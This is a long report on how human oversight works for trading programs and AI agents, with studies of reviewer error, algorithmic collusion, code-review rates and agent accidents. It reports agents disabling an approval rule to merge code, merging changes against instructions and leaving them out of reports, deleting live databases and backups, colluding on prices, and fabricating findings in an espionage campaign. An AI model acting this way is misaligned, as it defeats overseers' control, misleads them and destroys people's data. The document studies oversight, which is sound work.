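### Erosion or a change of method?

One reading of this history is that oversight eroded and regulators patched it after accidents. Another is that oversight moved from watching trades to setting limits, and markets improved as a result.

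The evidence on trading costs favours the more optimistic reading. Tarbert cited research showing that the gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed and that transaction costs had fallen. One of the studies, by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, used the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automatic price quotes in 2003, which reached different stocks at different times. Algorithmic trading narrowed the gap, especially in large stocks, and the staggered timing makes it unlikely that another market change was responsible. But the study covered a period of mostly rising prices and measured the effect of automation rather than of the limits that regulators added later. Trading costs can also be low when oversight is poor.

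The limits have a mixed record. In March 2020 the market-wide circuit breakers halted US share trading four times in ten days, and trading resumed each time. But on 24 August 2015 the price bands caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses, many in funds that hold baskets of shares, which made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. The market access rule had applied to Knight for about a year when the firm's router ran out of control, and in 2022 Citigroup's controls let through a large part of its mistaken order.

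Supervision of individual orders weakened and has not recovered. But people regained much of their overall control, first through the power to stop trading and finally, a decade later, through a usable record of it. The years from 2006 to 2010 fit the pessimistic reading best, because fast programs were already common and some orders reached exchanges without any check. Most of that period passed without a Flash Crash, which suggests weak control can go unnoticed for years.

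### What made rebuilding possible

Regulators could rebuild control partly because trading passes through exchanges. An exchange can reject an order, pause a market or disconnect a firm without the cooperation of whoever wrote the program, but currency trading has no central exchange to do this.

Licensing also helped. Someone who wants to trade shares on an exchange needs a licensed broker, and the SEC can fine the broker or take away its licence. The market access rule makes that broker responsible for customers it may know little about. The CFTC's difficulty with unregistered futures traders shows how much harder supervision is when a firm can connect directly to the exchange and has no licence to lose.

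Exchanges can also cancel trades, as they did after the Flash Crash, which makes it less risky to rely on limits that sometimes fail. Trading losses are also easy to measure, because every order has a price and a quantity. A firm can therefore decide in advance how much it is willing to lose and write that limit as a rule for a computer to apply. It can't do the same for an email that might reveal a secret, because the harm can't be calculated in this way.

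### Copying the safeguards for AI agents

These rules already apply to AI agents that trade shares. An order from a Robinhood customer's agent still goes through licensed brokers and is subject to the same price bands as any other order. Most other digital work has no equivalent rules for agents, and several researchers want to create them.

Reed, Austria and colleagues argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards no longer manages risk effectively. Agents act unpredictably and cannot reliably explain themselves, so a reviewer may learn little from one failure about whether it will happen again. They recommend technical limits on what an agent can do, live access to its logs, and possibly the authority to suspend it. These measures closely resemble the pre-trade controls, real-time monitoring and kill switches used in trading. They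 expect AI systems to do most of the monitoring, and note that a 2026 review for the UK's FCA recommended that the regulator develop such a system.

They also want to regulate the companies that supply AI models, because a bank that uses an agent may not know about weaknesses the agent's developer has found. The UK can already designate suppliers as critical to its financial system and require them to test how they would handle failures. Trading rules put most of the responsibility on the broker, which works because a broker can limit an order's size without understanding the strategy behind it. A company that uses an AI agent to negotiate contracts or write software would often have to understand the work to know what to limit.

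*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, such as penalties that grow with repeated violations. The exchange's response to excessive messages in Eurodollar futures worked much like this. The exchange had to be able to count each firm's messages and disconnect offenders, so a similar scheme for AI agents would need a way to tell whose agent took each action.

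Reed and colleagues identify another problem with relying on companies to monitor their own agents. A company that monitors closely collects evidence that it knew about a fault, which a regulator can use against it, while a company that monitors little can plead ignorance. The market access rule largely avoids this problem because a broker without adequate checks is breaking the rule even if none of its orders goes wrong.

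## Experiments on human supervisors and on simulated trading agents

Even with automatic limits on trading, people still have to notice alerts, approve unusual actions and decide when to switch a program off. Psychologists have tested people on similar tasks since the Second World War. In the past few years, researchers have also measured how many of an AI model's mistakes people catch and simulated markets in which programs learn to trade for themselves.

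### Watching for rare events

In 1943 Norman Mackworth began investigating why British radar operators missed German submarines. He designed a test in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). Bainbridge's half-hour limit rests on experiments of this kind.

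Researchers still disagree about why watchers miss more signals over time. Watchers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent work that puts more weight on the demand for stronger evidence and on brief lapses of attention. If that is right, motivation and breaks should help. In one early experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, performance improved after an interruption at 40 minutes.

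The classic tests had about 30 signals an hour, whereas someone watching a reliable trading program might wait months for a serious fault. The decline affects people who watch radar screens or machinery just as much, so it is not specific to software.

### Agreeing with a machine that is wrong

Even people who stay alert can accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46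 percent.

Training does not remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the others. These averages cover all six cases, so the gap on the three with planted errors was probably about twice as large. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped.

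Explanations don't reliably solve this problem either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that an AI system's reasons for its advice sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. People may not notice when this happens to them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI improved the diagnoses of 65 students and worsened those of 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, but they could not reliably tell good influence from bad. Still, more students improved than got worse, so a good system with poor supervision can produce better results than no system.

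### Checking the work of AI models and agents

Three studies from 2026 counted how many mistakes people caught in finished work. *EduPanel* had experts review an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, had people write small Python programs with a coding agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, showed employees of a large technology firm the record of a web-browsing agent's work and asked them whether the agent's answer was correct.

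| Work checked | Reviewers | Share of outputs with an error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of teaching videos | Experts | About 25% | 44% |
| Python programs | 36 people with at least basic Python | 67%, half of them hidden | 39% of hidden errors |
| Answers from web research | 12 technology workers | 50% | 54% |

In the Python study, the automatic checks that came with each task did not catch the hidden errors, but the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge would reveal this error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

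Participants went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of 71 such tasks, so laziness does not explain the misses. They ran a test that could expose the error only 35 times, and in five of those cases they misread the result. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 failures.

Beginner programmers fixed 17 percent of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, while experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent in the next three. An obvious failure also seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the contrast is only suggestive.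 In interviews, participants said they checked less when they were in a hurry, though the experiment did not vary the time allowed.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave reviewers a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Reviewers found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 percent instead of 73, and the published averages imply that reviewers accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. They were more confident in those mistakes with the new display. Many justified a wrong verdict by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

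Supervision was more useful in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested web pages designed to manipulate their users. In 14 of 16 tasks, people fell for the tricks less often when they supervised an agent, although they paid less attention to the rest of the page. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a scientist running experiments with a team of AI agents in a real laboratory detected between 12 and 26 percent of the errors made by some of the agents. These low rates are less alarming because the agents corrected many errors themselves. The agents tended to find faults in code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense.

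These trials probably overstate how well reviewers would do in practice, because errors were common. Suppose the experts in *EduPanel*, who also objected to 10 percent of correct ratings, reviewed 1,000 outputs of which ten were wrong. At the same rates, they would catch about four errors and object to 99 correct outputs, so roughly 96 percent of their objections would be mistaken. Reviewers whose objections are nearly always mistaken are likely to stop objecting. On the other hand, nobody loses money or a job over a laboratory task, and some of the programmers said they would have checked serious work more carefully. The doctors and radiologists were professionals, but none of these trials tested people who supervise trading systems for a living.

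### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The trials above give fairly good support to the part of their argument about attention while an agent is running.

The other part is that long use erodes skill, and the evidence for this comes mostly from other kinds of AI use. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity, as well as interviews and first-hand accounts from programmers who felt distant from code they had to review. A more direct measure comes from medicine. Endoscopists who routinely used AI during colonoscopies found precancerous lesions in 22.4 percent of examinations when it was unavailable, down from 28.4 percent, according to Communications of the ACM. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, Passi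 and colleagues, 2026), a year-long study of cancer specialists, found that early gains from AI hid a gradual loss of expertise.

Applying these findings to people who supervise agents is a reasonable inference, but spotting a lesion differs from judging a fifty-step plan, and weaker brain connectivity during one task does not prove a lasting loss of ability. A proper test would spend many months following people who supervise agents, compare them with colleagues who still do the work by hand, and count the planted errors each group catches.

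The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose fall into six groups:

- Friction: reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- Better choice of decisions: the agent asks only about actions that need human judgement, and presents related changes together.
- Monitoring of reviewers: employers watch for signs such as approvals that get faster while the work gets harder.
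- Training: reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- Scheduling: employers enforce breaks and rotate people between tasks.
- Role design: the person who approves an action does not benefit from it, and employers do not reward sheer volume.

Several of these come from research on older kinds of automation, and a few are new proposals. Nobody has tested the whole set on people supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that slow them down and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. They also argue that better displays and explanations would not be enough, because these rely on the same attention that fails. The web-research trial is consistent with that, since a better display made people faster and more confident but barely more accurate.

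### How programs learn to avoid competing

Checking orders one at a time would not have revealed the Flash Crash, nor would it reveal that programs had learned not to compete. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published simulations in which pricing programs learned to charge more than competitive prices, though nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

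An invented example shows how this can happen. Two programs sell the same product, and each sets either a high or a low price every day. Each earns $10 if both prices are high and $6 if both are low. If only one price is low, the program that set it earns $14 and the other earns $2. On any single day, a program earns more by setting the low price, whatever the other does.

Each program keeps a score for every price it could charge, given the prices both charged the day before. It usually picks the price with the higher score but sometimes tries the other at random. After each day it updates the score of the price it chose:

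new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (today's profit + ρ × best score available tomorrow)

Here α is how quickly the program learns and ρ is how much weight it gives to future profit. Suppose both programs have learned by trial and error to answer a low price with two days of low prices before going back to high. A program that undercuts the other earns 14 + 6 + 6 = $26 over three days, instead of the $30 it would have earned by leaving its price alone. The score for undercutting therefore falls, and both prices stay high. When Calvano and his colleagues forced one of their programs to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to higher prices.

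Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found something similar in a simulated financial market. Their programs play speculators who have private information about what an asset is worth. A speculator who trades heavily on this information moves the price and reveals the information, so speculators earn more as a group if they all hold back. In some markets the programs learned to hold back because they all traded aggressively for a while after any sudden price move, which suggested that someone had traded heavily. This works only if there is little random trading, since otherwise the programs can't tell whether a rival moved the price.

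In noisier markets, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose heavy trading earns either $28 or −$12 with equal chance, for an average of $8, while cautious trading always earns $5. A program starts with the correct scores of 8 and 5, learns at a rate of α = 0.2 and ignores future profit. One loss reduces the score for heavy trading to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−12) = 4. Because this is below 5, the program switches to cautious trading. It then rarely tries heavy trading again, so the low score may never be corrected. Had the score been too high, the program would have kept trading heavily and corrected it. If every program makes this mistake, they all trade cautiously and keep more of the profit, while other investors lose money and prices become less accurate.

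### Why checking each trade does not help

A supervisor who examined these orders would see small, cautious trades well within every limit, but the harm comes from the orders that the programs do not send. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, point out that neither automatic rules nor a review of anyone's intentions would detect such coordination, because nobody instructed the programs to coordinate. A regulator with data from every firm could make one program trade heavily in a test and see whether the others retaliate. But the test would miss programs that had merely given up on heavy trading too early, because they would not retaliate.

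Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that this should not be called collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement and Dou, Goldstein and Ji say there is none. The distinction matters a great deal in court, but other investors lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called.

It is less clear that such profits would last in a real market, because the simulated speculators are few and have private information. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses a different, theoretical market with many AI traders that learn only from prices. These traders all converge on the same strategy, and as their number grows, the profit of each falls towards zero. The most sophisticated human traders always earn more than the AI traders. Competition would remove the excess profit in that case, but many programs would still react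 to prices in the same way.

### Markets of language models

Language models do not need a long period of trial and error to keep prices high. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) builds on Fish and colleagues (2024), who found that language models acting as sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went, and the models' written plans included the aim of avoiding price wars. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five simulated firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce. The largest firms held back output, which kept prices up, and the smallest made more than twice the profit it would have made under ordinary competition.

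*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), in which language models acted as both buyers and sellers, found that groups of sellers running models from different companies were not always less prone to collude than groups running a single model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that letting sellers talk to one another made collusion more likely, and that instructions about oversight or urgency also changed their behaviour.

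High prices alone may not prove collusion, however. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated a classic auction experiment in which human traders reliably settle on the competitive price. Language models did not fully do so under any condition tested. A model that charges too much may therefore just be a poor trader, so researchers need to know how models price without colluding before they can measure collusion.

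Language models can also fail together much faster. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* gave three models a fake headline about a company whose shares they held, and all three sold everything. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made the same decision, the headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs. Automatic halts and loss limits that did not consult the model prevented the crashes.

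### Giving people the off-switch

In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues had Australian university students trade an asset whose true value they could work out from its remaining dividends. Prices in this kind of experiment often rise far above that value and then collapse. In 13 sessions the students could use simple trading programs as well as trade by hand, and in seven of those they could stop or replace a program whenever they liked. Four other sessions had only manual trading.

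The researchers expected the programs to keep prices closer to the true value, because choosing a program forces a trader to think ahead. But bubbles were as large and frequent as with manual trading, including in the sessions where students could stop their programs. Early rounds also had more flash crashes and wider gaps between buying and selling prices. The students were new to the programs, which may explain why the extra crashes came early. Because they were trading for their own profit, they also had little reason to stop a program that destabilised the market unless it was losing them money.

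## Coding agents and how much of their work people check

Software development offers the best evidence of how often people review AI agents' work in ordinary use, because programmers adopted agents early and their tools keep detailed records. Experiments can measure how many errors a reviewer catches, but not how often people review work outside the experiment.

### Where people can check

A coding agent starts from a request such as "fix the login error". It reads the relevant files, edits them and runs commands, including the program's automated tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again.

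A person can check this work at three points. The agent can ask for permission before each edit or command, as Anthropic's Claude Code does by default. When it finishes, it usually submits its edits as a pull request, a proposed change that people can read and discuss before someone merges it into the project's main code. After the merge, someone can decide when to release the new version and whether to restore the old one if it fails. Some teams release every merged change automatically, so the pull request is their last chance to stop a mistake before it reaches users.

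The timing of checks matters because some mistakes do damage long before anyone opens a pull request. A command that deletes a database takes effect as soon as it runs, but an error in a billing calculation usually harms nobody until release, so a reviewer may have hours or days to find it.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

The most detailed data on the first of these checks come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Each action was one use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. Anthropic also studied Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of this material, so they had Claude classify it and checked its judgements against internal data where they could.

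Software engineering made up nearly half of the sampled actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. People with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for new users. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

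When customers' agents worked on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions. On complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, the figure was 67 percent. Only 0.8 percent of all actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figures for human involvement are upper limits on what Anthropic could observe. In a sample its researchers checked, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. However, a customer's staff may have reviewed an agent's work later, where Anthropic could not see it. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. The data also give more weight to agents that take many steps, as coding agents do, so software's share of all agents may be well below half, and they cover only one company's models.

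### Less oversight or better-aimed oversight

Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise differently but not necessarily less. Instead of approving each step, they watch the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this interpretation. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. At least some of the oversight people gave up may therefore have been unnecessary.

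But interruptions are rare compared with actions. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, found that each prompt set off about ten actions on average. If experienced users interrupt one turn in eleven, that is about once every 110 actions. In the February data, only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they correct the agent about once every 350 actions.

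Anthropic acknowledges that the interruption rate may also have risen because experienced users attempt harder tasks. Neither study measured how many harmful actions the agents attempted or how many of those the users stopped, so we can't tell whether experienced users target their oversight better.

The later data show more clearly which decisions people still make. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change. When Claude also made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt. This division of labour resembles algorithmic trading, where people choose a program's strategy and limits but don't see its orders. The study left out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so the true average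 share of decisions made by people is probably lower.

Only 0.8 percent of agents' actions are irreversible, few enough for a person to check them all, provided the agent could recognise them and ask. In practice, Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and they can now hand these approvals to an AI model.

### Who reviews agents' code in public projects

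Even if nobody approved an agent's commands, someone may read the finished change. GitHub, a website where many software projects keep their code, records who commented on each pull request and who merged it. Researchers have used these records to measure review and have gotten very different results.

In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared 19,263 merged changes that developers made with an AI agent to 140,042 made without one in the same projects. Nobody but the author gave feedback on 79 percent of the AI-assisted changes, compared with 20 percent of the others. For AI-assisted changes by outside contributors, meaning people with no earlier code in the project, the paper's counts give 87 percent without such feedback, though its summary says about 80 percent. Projects merged outsiders' AI-assisted changes after about four hours on average, and outsiders' other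 changes after nearly four days. Gao and colleagues suspect that people used AI mainly for easy tasks, but did not test this.

More recent samples are smaller. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), an index of agents' public work, found that 44 percent of 230 merged agent changes in May and early June 2026 had no human reviewer other than the author. For mid-July to mid-August, Amplifying (2026) put the figure at 55 percent of 268. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, but the index had changed which agents it covered, so this is weak evidence of a trend. The share of Claude Code's changes that a person reviewed rose from 33 to 44 percent.

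Two other studies found much less difference in how often people review agents' code and human code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reported that 61 percent of 33,596 agent pull requests received no review of any kind. But in projects with both agent and human authors, a person took part in reviewing 30 percent of agents' changes and 31 percent of people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that across 2,860 projects, the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 12 percent in February 2026, slightly below the rate for human code.

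| Study | What counts as unreviewed | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | No feedback from anyone but the author | 79% | 20% |
| Amplifying, May–June 2026 | No human reviewer but the author | 44% | Not measured |
| Amplifying, July–August 2026 | No human reviewer but the author | 55% | Not measured |
| Duma and colleagues | No review by a person, in projects with both kinds of author | 70% | 69% |
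| Agarwal and colleagues, February 2026 | No human review at all | 12% | 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, average across projects | Nobody but the author took part | 75% | 52% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers classify the developer who ran the agent. If only that developer checked a change, it counts as unreviewed when the developer is considered the author, but as reviewed when the agent is. In Gao and colleagues' data, fewer than 2 percent of the merged changes that agents submitted from their own accounts lacked human feedback, probably because the developer then counted as someone other than the author.

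It makes sense to count a developer's check of an agent's work as human oversight of AI, which favours the lower figures. But the developer is also the person most likely to believe that the agent did what it was told, and when nobody else reviews the code, it doesn't get a fresh look from a colleague. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes a study by Raida and Hou in which 79 percent of 25,264 agent pull requests were each handled by a single developer, even in small teams that used agents heavily.

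GitHub's records are also an imperfect measure of attention. A developer can read a change carefully and merge it without leaving a comment, or comment without reading it. Duma and colleagues found that about a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2 percent of their comments on people's changes. Still, some reviewers clearly do a lot of work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding that people revised nearly half of Claude Code's changes before merging them, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites another finding, that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

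Projects also seem to choose what to review. In projects that merged some changes unread, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69 percent of agents' changes to tests had no review, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. All these studies cover public projects, and companies that keep their code private may behave differently.

### When an agent gives the approval

A recorded approval does not prove that a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines 12 weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London financial software start-up with three engineers, where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October, the company required someone other than the author to approve every change to its main code. Over the next two weeks, all 263 changes, excluding routine updates by a bot, met this rule. But for 71 of them (27 percent), the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account.

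Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agent, but did not record which. GitHub displayed all 71 as ordinary approvals by the technical lead, so a researcher counting human reviews would have included them. In 57 cases, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work.

The agents' access also let them change the rules. On 29 September, before the stricter period began, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two changes. Its report omitted the merges, and the team discovered them through a routine query. Instructions alone were a weak control, but only three of the 45 standing corrections the team wrote for its agents had a technical mechanism to enforce them fully.

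Bashi AI is one small company, and Manji, who wrote the study, also manages its engineers. But any company that lets agents use employees' accounts could have the same gap in its records. GitHub already allows separate accounts for automated tools, and Manji recommends using them and counting only approvals from people.

### The case for ending human review

Some researchers think people should stop reviewing most code. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can do everything human reviewers do, including finding defects and explaining code to colleagues, faster and at lower cost. He also argues that making people review everything agents write gives a false sense of security, because AI-generated code looks plausible and the review queue grows faster than anyone can read it. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, major design choices and regulated software.

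The volume of code supports part of this argument. The software company PostHog reports in *10,000 PRs a month is easy* that it merged 1,441 changes in January 2026 and 4,725 in June with only 10 percent more engineers, or about three times as many changes per engineer. In the experiments on reviewers, people missed about half of the errors in agents' finished work.

The best evidence for Monperrus's view comes from Vercel, a web-hosting company that used an AI classifier to sort changes by risk. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that the company reversed none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and two of 513 similar changes that people reviewed. The only change that caused an incident was one the classifier had marked as high-risk and a person had approved. These results support dropping review for low-risk changes, though the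 company could reverse only changes whose faults someone noticed. They provide no evidence that agents can replace people on risky changes.

Other data suggest that AI-assisted code has more defects. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) collects several studies, including one by CodeRabbit that found about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-assisted changes as in human ones. Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers, found that incidents per change more than tripled as teams used more AI. Osmani points out that both companies sell tools for this market. In the Faros data, the number of changes merged without review rose by only 31 percent, so missing reviews probably explain little of the increase in incidents. Rushed reviews could explain more.

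AI reviewers may also share the blind spots of the agents whose code they check. Monperrus suggests using several different models, and one experiment that Osmani describes gives this some support. An engineer ran four AI review tools on 146 changes, and 93 percent of the places they flagged were each flagged by only one tool. A company that relies on one tool may therefore miss most of what the others would find. Monperrus offers no new experiment and says that researchers still need to compare agents and people on code with known defects.

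### Deleted databases and files

The best-known accidents with coding agents happened before there was a finished change to review. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus, was doing a routine task for the start-up PocketOS when it found a key to the live database in the code. The agent also deleted the backups.

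In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. In September, Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files, in 103 seconds according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the accident to a type of link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. A program that follows such a link while deleting can wipe the original files.

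Monperrus's argument about reviewing finished changes has little bearing on these accidents, because the agents did the damage with commands they ran while still working. Requiring approval for every command might have prevented some of it, but a tired user could easily have approved deleting what the agent called a test database. Once the command was running, nine seconds left almost no time to react. It would have been safer to keep live data and backups where the agents could not reach them. These limits work like the automatic checks on trading orders.

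*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Like the list of trading accidents, this count does not give an accident rate.

### Inside the AI laboratories

AI laboratories give their own agents unusually large amounts of work. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, reports that Claude writes about 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges. An internal agent merges more than half of all code, and the average engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Clinton writes that engineers set the direction and are responsible for final approval.

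That approval can no longer involve reading everything. Manji cites an October 2026 report in which Anthropic says it merges more than 30,000 changes a day and its engineers review the intent of a change rather than every line. If reviewers spent five minutes on each change, they would need 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 full-time reviewers. According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, people used to review everything but now review code where their expertise matters, while Claude handles style, bugs and tests.

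More of the code may now be getting a serious reading, though from AI rather than a person. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16 percent of the company's pull requests received substantive comments before it introduced an AI reviewer, and 54 percent did afterwards. The reviewer is a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel and check one another's findings, with more agents on larger changes. It cannot approve a change, and Anthropic describes approval as "still a human call". Other companies have gone further, and Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes an agent that approves changes itself.

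Mistakes in an AI lab's code can spread further than mistakes in most software, because some of that code trains and tests later models. A faulty safety test could make all the models the lab checks with it look safer than they are.

Agents' share of research is harder to measure than the amount of code they write, because an agent can write all the code for an experiment while a person chooses the question and interprets the result. Anthropic's numbers also don't show how many agents work together under one person, but examples from outside the laboratories suggest the possible scale. Osmani describes a developer, Kun Chen, who runs 20 to 30 agents in parallel and merges about 40 changes a day. Chen has largely stopped reading code. He writes detailed plans beforehand and relies on automatic checks afterwards. At Bashi AI, Manji's computer recorded activity in more than 2,100 agent sessions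 in about a month, with one agent assigning work to others and merging the results.

Even if people read every line of a laboratory's code, they could not tell how a new model will behave, because that depends on what the model learns during training. To find out, they have to test the model itself.

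## Cybersecurity, online advertising and content moderation

Most changes to a company's code can wait a few hours for a reviewer, but the response to a stolen password can't, because the thief may already be using it. Online advertisements have to be chosen while the page loads, which leaves no time for a person to choose them. In content moderation, where platforms decide which posts to remove or hide, the main difficulty is the number of posts.

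### Attacks that need few people

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work and at peak times carried out several operations a second.

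People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the review took five to twenty minutes. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter jobs, a person spent one minute reviewing for every 18 to 30 minutes of AI work, so one operator could have run about twenty such jobs at once.

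The attackers could not drop the reviews entirely, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company could see only the use of its own models, and it inferred the division of labour from the speed and volume of requests. Individual requests had looked legitimate, but the sustained activity revealed the campaign. Anthropic then took ten days to map its full extent.

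By late 2026 such attacks no longer required a government's resources. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents. Attackers were combining software meant for testing defences with cheap AI models. The NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of those it saw. But the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people. They were easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change.

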